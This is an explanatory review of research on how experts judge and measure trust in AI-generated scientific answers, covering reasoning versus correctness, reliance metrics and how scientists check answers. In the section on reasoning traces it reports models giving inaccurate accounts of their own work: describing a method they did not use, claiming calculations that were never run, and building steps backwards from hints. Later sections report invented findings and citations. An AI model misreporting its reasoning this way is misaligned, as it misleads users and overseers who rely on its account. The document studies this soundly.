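# How experts judge trust in AI-generated scientific answers: the roles of reasoning quality and correctness

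## What an expert is asked to trust in an AI's scientific answer

Scientists now ask AI systems questions from their own fields and get replies much like a colleague's, with a conclusion, an argument for it and often some papers to read. They then have to decide whether to believe the reply and whether to use it. Research on expert trust in AI is about what drives those decisions, particularly how much they depend on the quality of the argument and how much on whether the conclusion is true. The most relevant participants are domain experts, meaning people with research-level or professional knowledge of the field in question. Many of the experiments instead recruited students, trivia players or members of the public, so interpreting any result requires knowing who took part.

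These systems are large language models. Developers train them on a very large amount of text instead of programming the steps for producing a reply by hand. The trained model writes its reply one word at a time. In some systems, a search program first finds papers relevant to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input, so the reply can draw on those passages and link to them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval.

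By late 2026 the best models are very good at well-posed scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 unpublished research calculations collected from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), and AI agents have settled major open problems in mathematics. Some lower scores on older tests were due to flaws in the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, after physics faculty and their graduate researchers repaired flawed questions and grading for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). Models still seem weak at choosing which problems are worth solving, and weaker systems remain in use. An expert who asks a top model a well-defined question will usually get a correct answer, but she can't tell from the model's overall record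 whether the particular answer she is reading is correct.

### The parts of an answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's response into an answer, an explanation and sources. For a scientific question, these are the conclusion, the reasoning and the cited evidence, and any one of them can be wrong even when the other two are sound.

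Correctness is whether a conclusion is true, and perceived correctness is whether the reader thinks it is. Much of the research concerns the gap between the two. Reasoning quality depends on whether the steps on the page are relevant, consistent and sufficient to support the conclusion. When an answer cites a paper, the expert is also asked to trust that the paper exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. Kim and colleagues point to earlier audits in which AI search engines often attached inaccurate sources and ChatGPT made up references on medical topics.

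An AI can use the right method and still give a wrong answer, as one did in a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI teammates. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine on the periodic table. Boron has atomic number 5 and fluorine 9, so the midpoint is (5 + 9)/2 = 7, which is nitrogen. An AI nicknamed RodeRunner used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon, with a confidence score of 93%. Another, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with a clear explanation and a score of 87%. The players avoided the error because they could do the sum in their heads, and they kept nitrogen, which they had already settled on. They would have lost the points if they had gone by the confidence scores, and they would have given RodeRunner most of the credit if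 they had marked it on its method.

### Right and wrong conclusions, sound and faulty reasoning

A conclusion can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or faulty, which makes four combinations. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted how often each occurred in 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately.

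| | No error in the reasoning | An error in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0 | 83 |

Most solutions either reach a correct result through sound reasoning or reach a wrong result through a faulty step. In both cases, the quality of the argument is a good guide to whether the conclusion is correct. It misleads when sound reasoning accompanies a wrong result or a faulty step accompanies a correct one.

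The total of 24 right conclusions with an error somewhere overstates the problem, because only two of those solutions lacked a working argument for the answer. In eight others, the error was in an exploratory line or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that left the requested result unchanged. For the two exceptions, part of one question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" on the grounds that an amplitude falls. The answer was right because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too. In the other case, the model assumed that certain values come in identical pairs, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. The question was how many values lie below 14, so the count was still correct.

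Two in 237 is a low rate, although the lead author had to rule on the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The rate can be far higher in much weaker models. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-generated school arithmetic, where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid arguments had no fault in grammar or arithmetic, but used the wrong quantities. For instance, a step that should add salivary glands to another organ count might use the number of manatees instead, and still come out right because both numbers happen to be 21. These results show that a correct answer can come with invalid reasoning and that the flaw can be hard to spot, but they don't show how often this happens with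 a leading model.

The zero in the table arises because Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, so a solution with a false conclusion must contain at least one. Similarly, in logic, a valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. Good reasoning with a wrong conclusion must therefore mean something looser. In RodeRunner's carbon example, the plan was good but there was a slip in carrying it out. An argument can also be impeccable apart from one false input, such as a misquoted constant. And a lot of scientific reasoning is not deductive, so the evidence can strongly favour a hypothesis that later turns out to be false, even if nobody reasoned badly. These cases probably look quite different to an expert, who might spot a misquoted constant at a glance but would have no mistake to find in sound reasoning from misleading evidence.

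### Where the reasoning on the page comes from

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" broadly, to mean any text that gives reasons for an answer. The explanations a scientist sees can have quite different origins.

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. Users of commercial systems mostly do not see it. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is text written after the answer is fixed, to justify it, and a different model can write it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and traces, GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations.

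None of these texts necessarily describes how the model reached its conclusion. This applies to the trace as well as to an explanation that another model wrote afterwards. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation that the researchers could find no evidence of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to it.

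Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite work arguing that such tests are too strict, because a hint can influence the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them. They argue that researchers should measure and improve how well the written reasoning matches the model's computation, rather than discard the reasoning because the match is imperfect.

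Nwadike and colleagues also distinguish two properties that readers easily confuse. A trace is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and fit together. A physicist who wants to know whether a derivation holds needs only validity, because a correct proof is correct however the model produced it. Faithfulness starts to matter when she cannot check every step. If she reads "the boundary terms vanish" and assumes this was checked, she is treating the text as a record of work, which it may not be.

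### Judging without knowing

Experts often have to trust an AI's scientific answer because they can't check it, or because checking would take too much time or effort. A typical problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in adjacent specialties considerably longer. Redoing each calculation in full would give an expert a second opinion but wouldn't save any time.

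Some questions are also open, so there is no settled answer to look up, and these may well be the questions a researcher most wants help with. An answer can also fall outside the reader's own specialty, because modern fields are narrow. Chandra and colleagues do not believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. A physicist can therefore be a domain expert on one physics question and an educated outsider on the next.

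Researchers who run experiments on trust have a similar problem, because they score correctness against reference answers, which can also be wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

A reader who doesn't check an answer has to infer whether it is right from cues in it, such as a quotation or a coherent argument. Fluency is a poor cue because, as Kim and colleagues note, model responses are often fluent and convincing even when they are wrong.

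### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The standard account of trust in machines predates language models. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. A scientist might lose a month to a dead end or publish an error.

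Reliance is behaviour. A scientist relies on an AI when she lets its answer shape her own answer or her next action. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, whatever the operator's level of trust.

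The reverse happens too. A researcher with a deadline may use a summary she only half believes, which is reliance with little trust.

Acceptance is narrower than either. It is a yes-or-no decision to take one particular answer as right, or to adopt it. The trivia team accepted Magicarp's answer of nitrogen, but they already had that answer, so the AI did not change what they did. A biologist might reject an AI's conclusion but spend the afternoon on a paper it cited, in which case the answer has still shaped her work. And someone who trusts a system in general can reject a given answer because it contradicts her own measurement.

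An expert may also be asked to trust an AI either before seeing its output, by letting it act, or afterward, by deciding whether to use its answer. Gor and colleagues call the first delegation and the second adoption. Under their rules, a team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own, but still read its suggestions when the team conferred. A player could therefore distrust the AI's judgment about when to answer but still value its knowledge. Setting an AI agent to run an analysis overnight is delegation, while reading its reply to a question and deciding whether to use it is adoption. The quality of the reasoning shown can directly affect only adoption, because people who delegate have nothing to read yet.

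### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See's review is largely about people who trusted automation too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. The aim is appropriate reliance, which depends partly on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

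Lee and See also describe three bases of trust. Performance is the system's record of doing the job. Process is the algorithms that govern its behaviour, and whether they suit the task. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A scientist with a single AI answer and no track record to go on would naturally rely on process, and the written reasoning looks like a description of it. But a model's explanation need not describe its algorithms. The scientist can usefully assess the explanation as an argument, though this is not the same as understanding the machine.

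Researchers apply the idea to AI answers one at a time. Over-reliance means accepting or following a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a right one. Palod and colleagues similarly define appropriate trust as trusting correct answers and distrusting incorrect ones.

This is a harder standard than calibration to a system's overall ability. Suppose a physicist had accepted all 50 of Astra's answers unread. She would have been right 49 times, and her high opinion of the system would have closely matched its accuracy, but she would also have accepted the one wrong answer. She lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust that changes with the system's capability across tasks and over time. Reading the reasoning is worth her time only if it helps her tell the wrong answer from the other 49, and a high rating of the system, even a deserved one, is not evidence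 that it does.

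## How trust, reliance and acceptance are measured

Experiments measure trust, reliance and acceptance in several ways, and the results often differ because the methods measure different things. A rating scale measures a person's opinion of the system, but researchers need other methods to find out whether that person would catch one wrong answer in fifty. Asking the person to judge an answer right or wrong measures belief in that answer, while recording whether they revise their own answer or open a source measures behaviour.

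*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people relied on AI advice when they should and ignored it when they shouldn't. Twenty recruited laypeople or crowd workers. Most tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. An AI's reply to a research question is open-ended and can be partly right, so the measures need some adapting to fit it.

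### Ratings of trust

A trust scale is a list of statements that people rate by how much they agree, for example from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. The Trust in Explainable AI scale includes the statement "I am wary of the AI", and agreeing with it lowers the score. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) left this statement out, as earlier work recommended, because the scale is more internally consistent without it. Perhaps people misread negatively worded statements, or perhaps wariness isn't simply the opposite of trust, since a scientist can think highly of a tool and still be wary of it.

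Ratings are easy to collect, and they work even for open questions where nobody can score the answer. But a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. It can also be unclear what people are rating. Martin-Boyle and colleagues worded their questions to be about the language model alone, but still doubted whether participants had separated it from the interface.

Ratings also can't safely replace observing behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that self-reports, such as ratings of trust and confidence, don't necessarily capture how people rely on an AI. Even if ratings and behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the ratings would account for only 25% of the variation in behaviour.

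### Judging an answer right or wrong

A more direct method is to show people an answer and ask whether it is correct. Palod and colleagues did this, and paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement so that they had a reason to think about it. The judgement measures perceived correctness. Once a researcher compares it with the reference answer, three rates follow:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
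| Over-reliance | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown |
| Under-reliance | right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted |

Over-reliance and false trust are easy to confuse because both count the wrong answers that a reader accepted. Over-reliance divides that number by all the wrong answers she saw, and false trust divides it by all the answers she accepted. A worked example below shows why the difference matters.

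Papers also define these rates differently. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix express over-reliance and under-reliance as shares of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Percentages with the same name may therefore not be comparable across papers.

An expert may judge an answer right and still not use it. A physicist, for example, may think a derivation is probably correct but refuse to build on it until she has redone the hard step. A yes-or-no question also does not distinguish people who are nearly certain from people who are guessing.

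Confidence ratings recover some of this lost detail, provided it is clear what people are rating their confidence in. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had people rate their confidence in their own edits and in the quality of the finished text. Both ratings are about the person's own work rather than the AI's answer, so a high score could come from trusting the AI's draft or from having fixed everything that was wrong with it. Whether people rate their own work or the AI's answer, the rating is informative about their judgement only when researchers compare it with correctness. People who say they are 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten.

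### First answers and final answers

A reader who accepts a correct answer from an AI may have learned it from the AI or may have known it already. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore objects to simple counts of acceptance, because they mix discernment with cases where the person and the AI happened to agree.

Researchers usually address this problem by recording a person's answer before and after they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did this. Gor and colleagues used the same method with their trivia teams and measured under-reliance at 3.9% and over-reliance at 1.7%. The players were experienced and could discuss each question, so these low rates may not apply to a scientist reading alone.

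When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Suppose a chemist estimates a melting point at 120 °C, the AI's answer is 160 °C, and she settles on 130 °C. She has moved 10 degrees out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped. The measure is undefined when the first answer and the advice are the same. It also doesn't depend on correctness, so the chemist scores 0.25 whether the true melting point is 160 °C or 120 °C.

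Schemmer and colleagues' own two measures do take correctness into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them case by case, and in words they come to this:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person started wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right ÷ all cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person started right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right ÷ all cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong.

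Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people let correct advice fix their mistakes, and relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. Neither means much alone, because someone who never changes her mind has a relative self-reliance of 100% and a relative AI reliance of zero, and someone who always defers has the reverse.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of typical values by pooling ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, who ranged from dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists to crowd workers classifying reviews. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Because every decision had two options, these figures are the relative AI reliance and the relative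 self-reliance. People mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from bad advice but also meant they rejected a lot of good advice.

Relative self-reliance is hard to estimate when scientists use strong models, because its denominator includes only questions that the AI got wrong and the scientist first got right by herself. If an AI gets 49 of 50 questions right, at most one question can count. The measure also requires scientists to record their own conclusion before they read the AI's, which they don't normally do and which may make them keener to defend it.

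### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to say yes

If explanations make people accept more right answers and also more wrong ones, signal detection theory can be used to assess whether the explanations helped. It splits the change in acceptance into a change in how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and a change in how ready they are to accept any answer.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Right answers tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reader sets a threshold and accepts every answer whose impression exceeds it. Berger and colleagues apply this to AI advice by treating acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Over-reliance is then the false-alarm rate, and under-reliance is one minus the hit rate.

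Writing H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the reader's average impressions of right and wrong answers. If d′ is zero, she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, is the criterion, the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. She tends to reject answers when c is positive and accept them when it is negative.

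In a hypothetical experiment, readers accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones when the answers come without explanations. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

Without explanations, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.40) = −0.253. So d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 = 0.78, and c = −½ (0.524 − 0.253) = −0.14.

With explanations, z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.60) = 0.253, so d′ = 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 and c = −½ (1.282 + 0.253) = −0.77.

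| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| With explanations | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Discrimination and the criterion are both measured in standard deviations, so their changes can be compared. Discrimination rose by 0.25 and the criterion fell by 0.63, so most of the change was a greater readiness to accept.

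If the explanations had changed only the criterion, readers would have accepted 88% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, which is close to what happened. If the explanations had only improved discrimination (d′), readers would have accepted 74% of the right answers, and their acceptance of wrong answers would have fallen to 35%.

Even the small gain in d′ depends on the bell-curve assumption. Suppose half of the AI's answers are right. Without explanations, readers correctly judge 70% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. With explanations, they correctly judge 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which is again 65% overall. Plain accuracy therefore shows no improvement, because readers reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones by the same amount. A researcher who reported only that acceptance of right answers rose from 70% to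 90% would be accurate but very misleading.

Real experiments can produce similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the study's overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice also didn't detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

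The criterion can also be too strict. Berger and colleagues' average hit rate of 34% and false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. Their participants were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the invented example because they cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

In a small sample, someone may accept every right answer, which makes H 100% and d′ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used signal detection to study whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, applied a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and doing the same for false alarms. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones.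 With the correction, someone who accepts all four right answers gets a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 90%, and someone who accepts three gets 70%. One changed judgement moves the rate by 20 points, so one person's d′ on eight questions is very rough, and researchers need statistical models that pool people and questions.

### Why false trust depends on the AI's accuracy

Over-reliance and d′ don't depend arithmetically on how often the AI is right, but false trust does. If the readers with explanations in the invented example see 100 answers, 50 of them right, they accept 45 of the right answers (90%) and 30 of the wrong ones (60%). Of the 75 answers they accept, 30 are wrong, so false trust is 40%.

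If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same readers accept, on average, 85.5 of the 95 right answers and 3 of the 5 wrong ones in every 100. False trust is then 3 ÷ 88.5 accepted answers, or about 3%.

| AI accuracy | False trust without explanations | False trust with explanations | False trust if the reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5% |

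The readers do not change between the rows. With explanations, they still accept 60% of the wrong answers they see, but they see far fewer wrong answers. False trust is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often an accepted answer will be wrong in a particular setting, but a poor basis for comparing readers across studies whose AIs differ in accuracy.

Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, partly because false trust is rare with a nearly perfect AI, which makes every kind of explanation look harmless. They also point out that a reader can minimise false trust by rejecting every answer, so it needs to be paired with another measure, such as the share of right answers accepted. The 50% design is less realistic, since the best models now get most well-posed scientific questions right.

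Whether readiness to accept answers is a fault also depends on the AI's accuracy. At 95% accuracy, readers in the invented example judge 69.5% of the answers correctly without explanations and 87.5% with them, almost entirely because they accept more answers. Berger and colleagues' model also implies that when the AI is more accurate than the person, taking more of its advice raises the person's accuracy, even if she is poor at telling good advice from bad. But a reader who accepted every answer without looking would be right 95% of the time, more often than the readers with explanations. Reading before deciding is better than accepting everything only if catching a wrong answer matters much more than keeping a right one, which is often true in science, or if d′ is well above 1.

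### What people do with an answer

Judging answers on demand is an artificial task. In ordinary work, a scientist opens a source, asks a follow-up question or perhaps rewrites a paragraph, and software can log these actions without interrupting her. The logs record what she did, but researchers usually have to guess why. Someone who opens no sources may be credulous, or may know the literature well enough not to need them. Extra clicks can result from careful checking or from a confusing interface.

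*PaperTrail* is a useful case because it combined logs and ratings and studied working researchers. Thirty-eight scientists and research engineers from NASA centres took part in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. The analysis covers 26 of them, after exclusions for reasons such as rushing through without using the tools, typing gibberish or being held up by slow responses. All worked in technical fields, but the materials were four papers on the exploration of Mars, and the team screened out anyone who knew those papers well. The participants were therefore closer to scientists reading in a neighbouring field than to specialists.

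Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words and could ask a chatbot about the papers. The first draft compared the four papers, and the second defended one of them against likely criticism from reviewers. For one draft they used a conventional interface, where clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the passage it came from. For the other they used PaperTrail, which splits the answers and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It shows the evidence behind each claim, and shows in red the relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. This within-subjects design compared each person's results across the two interfaces, and the order of the interfaces varied from person to person.

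The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word changes between draft and final text ÷ number of words in the longer text)

A word change is an insertion, a deletion or a substitution. The count excludes minor words such as "the" but includes "not". A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. If a draft has 150 counted words and someone replaces 30 of them, the score is 0.8.

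Researchers' trust in the language model fell from 4.22 with the conventional interface to 3.68 with PaperTrail's claim-by-claim display, on the 7-point scale (p = 0.015). They kept about three-quarters of the model's text with either interface (reliance was 0.73 and 0.75, p = 0.313). Their confidence in their own work did not clearly change either (4.27 and 4.05). They clicked more with PaperTrail, about 12 times against 8, but the numbers varied so widely that this could easily be chance (p = 0.137). They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

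The most obvious explanation is time pressure. The guideline was 20 minutes per task, and a new question took around 90 seconds to answer. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This fits Lee and See's point that workload affects reliance whatever the level of trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people may also have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to serious problems. The sample of 26 people is also too small to confidently rule out a modest difference in editing.

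The edit score counts deleting a "not", which reverses a claim, the same as swapping one adjective for another. More importantly, nobody scored the drafts or the final texts for correctness. The study therefore measured reliance but not over-reliance, since some of the text the participants kept may well have been correct.

Trust ratings can stop predicting behaviour when the interface changes. With the conventional interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Someone who looked only at the trust ratings would have concluded that PaperTrail made people more careful, but their editing suggests it didn't.

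*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems and discussed where they go for help. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but relied on AI more. They worried about looking incompetent in front of a person, whereas AI was private and available at any hour. One student thought AI was terrible at maths but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

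This is a very small study of students, and it measured reliance by self-report rather than observation. Established scientists may be less afraid of looking foolish, although they also get stuck when no colleague is around. If convenience also drives their use of AI, lowering their trust in it won't necessarily reduce how much they use it.

Some systems combine attitude and behaviour into one score. The chatbot in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) estimates a user's trust from whether she accepts or rejects its outputs (an effective weight of about 85%) and from her own ratings (about 15%). A single score is convenient for software that has to decide when to display a warning. In the PaperTrail study, though, such a score would have dropped only slightly, hiding the most interesting result, that trust fell clearly while users kept the AI's text as much as before.

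## How scientists check an AI answer, and which errors they miss

The quickest way for scientists to check an AI's answer is to compare it with what they already know. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. The summary included the claim that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper analysed poems about environmental change by members of two community groups. It did not test memory or report a figure of 27%. He caught the error only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and a precise number makes a sentence look as though someone has checked it.

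Scientists often ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they can check only part of an answer from memory. They can also test the numbers and technical terms, look for contradictions, open the sources or ask follow-up questions.

### From reading to opening the sources

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how scientists check AI answers. Martin-Boyle also led the PaperTrail experiment. The team, from NASA's Langley Research Center and the University of Minnesota, had ten Langley scientists and engineers think aloud while reading AI answers about their own papers.

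All ten scientists compared the answers with the papers. They were strict about numbers, equations and technical terms. One checked whether information came from the text or from a figure, and whether the system had pointed to the right section. Five noticed an answer that contradicted itself. A reader can look for contradictions without knowing the subject, but a consistent answer may still be false.

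Some experts built checks into their questions. One wrote deliberately misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them, and another made part of each question easy and part very hard.

In November 2026, Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for scientists, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several said that in their ordinary work they checked AI answers against the original publications instead of accepting a summary. They worried about confident answers that contain subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Opening the cited papers helps with the first problem but not much with the second, because the contrary evidence is in papers that the AI left out.

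The scientists also had concerns beyond correctness, which Ai2 grouped under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A researcher might refuse to use a correct result because she can't inspect how the AI produced it, or because the AI read confidential files in the process.

Other interviews suggest that bad experiences with AI drive a lot of this checking. Drug-development experts interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) had come across invented papers, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries. Several checked AI output against the originals or with other tools, and one had stopped using AI to find literature. A researcher interviewed about literature reviews for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." These accounts are self-reported and may overstate how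 carefully people check.

### Asking a follow-up question

Asking the AI a follow-up question takes less effort than opening a paper. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

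Not every follow-up is a check. Liao and colleagues measured requests for clarification, checking or revision, so a request to shorten a paragraph could count as much as a question about whether a derivation holds. A scientist can also check an answer without a follow-up, by reading the cited paper. The true rate of checking could therefore be higher or lower than a third. More follow-ups on expert requests might mean that scientists are more careful with them, or only that the first answers were worse. Even when a follow-up is a real check, the same model replies and may repeat its mistake.

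OpenAI was also studying its own product. Two of the three authors are affiliated with the company and the third is a paid contractor. The participants had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists. Even so, about 45% of the 251 scientists who answered an accompanying survey said the time they had to spend checking or correcting answers limited the model's usefulness, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

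### Seven kinds of error

To find out which errors scientists miss, researchers need to know what was wrong with the answers, so message logs and interviews aren't enough. Martin-Boyle and colleagues began by working out what kinds of error there were.

Two of the study's authors wrote 68 questions about nine papers they had published. One works on aeroacoustics, the study of noise from airflow, and the other on testing materials without damaging them. For each question, a search program picked up to 60 relevant sentences from the papers, and Mixtral, a small open model, wrote an answer from them. The two experts wrote feedback on all 68 answers. They and the system's developer then went through the feedback line by line and labelled each problem.

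The experts and the developer produced 49 different labels. They had 20 in common, while 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. One question was about how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it to use. The developer labelled the answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information. The expert specified that it left out the main early test, which had provided most of the lessons about improving the equipment.

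The team merged the labels into seven categories, and an answer can belong to several at once.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The system gave differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, when the differences in the paper ranged from 1% to 14%. |
| Hallucination (plausible but invented content) | It expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and built an explanation on the mistake. |
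| Incomplete answer | On the limitations of a method, it discussed computing costs but left out the paper's main point, that the number of data combinations grows exponentially. |
| Question interpretation | When an expert asked how diffractive optics are made, it described their properties and uses. |
| Synthesis | It described a theme of "all three papers" when it had been working from four. |
| Formatting | It referred to points A and B without defining them. |
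| System failure | It replied that a paper didn't state the design of a microphone array, when the whole purpose of the paper was to explain that design. |

Some of these errors are hard to see because every sentence in the answer is true. The expert who asked how diffractive optics are made said, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." Other errors are obvious, but only to a specialist. When the same expert asked what a diffractive optic is, the system listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle the device works by.

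Experts generally like an AI that admits what it doesn't know, but system failures can make these admissions wrong. One expert was pleased that the system wouldn't guess at numbers in figures it couldn't read, and called this "a very virtuous response". The system also replied that a paper gave no specific numerical results, when they were in a table on page 8. Someone who hadn't read the paper might have mistaken this error for modesty and trusted the system more.

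### What ten scientists noticed

The second phase tested whether other experts would find the same errors. The ten Langley scientists and engineers had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions, three about each paper and three about all of them. In a two-hour session they read the answers for the first time and commented freely. They then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the error categories. The checklist left out system failures, because identifying those requires knowing how the software works.

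The table gives the number of experts, out of ten, who identified some of the main errors in each part.

| Error | Commenting freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstanding the question | 8 | 1 |
| Getting details wrong within a correct outline | 8 | 2 |
| Ignoring a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
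| Inventing citation details | 1 | 8 |

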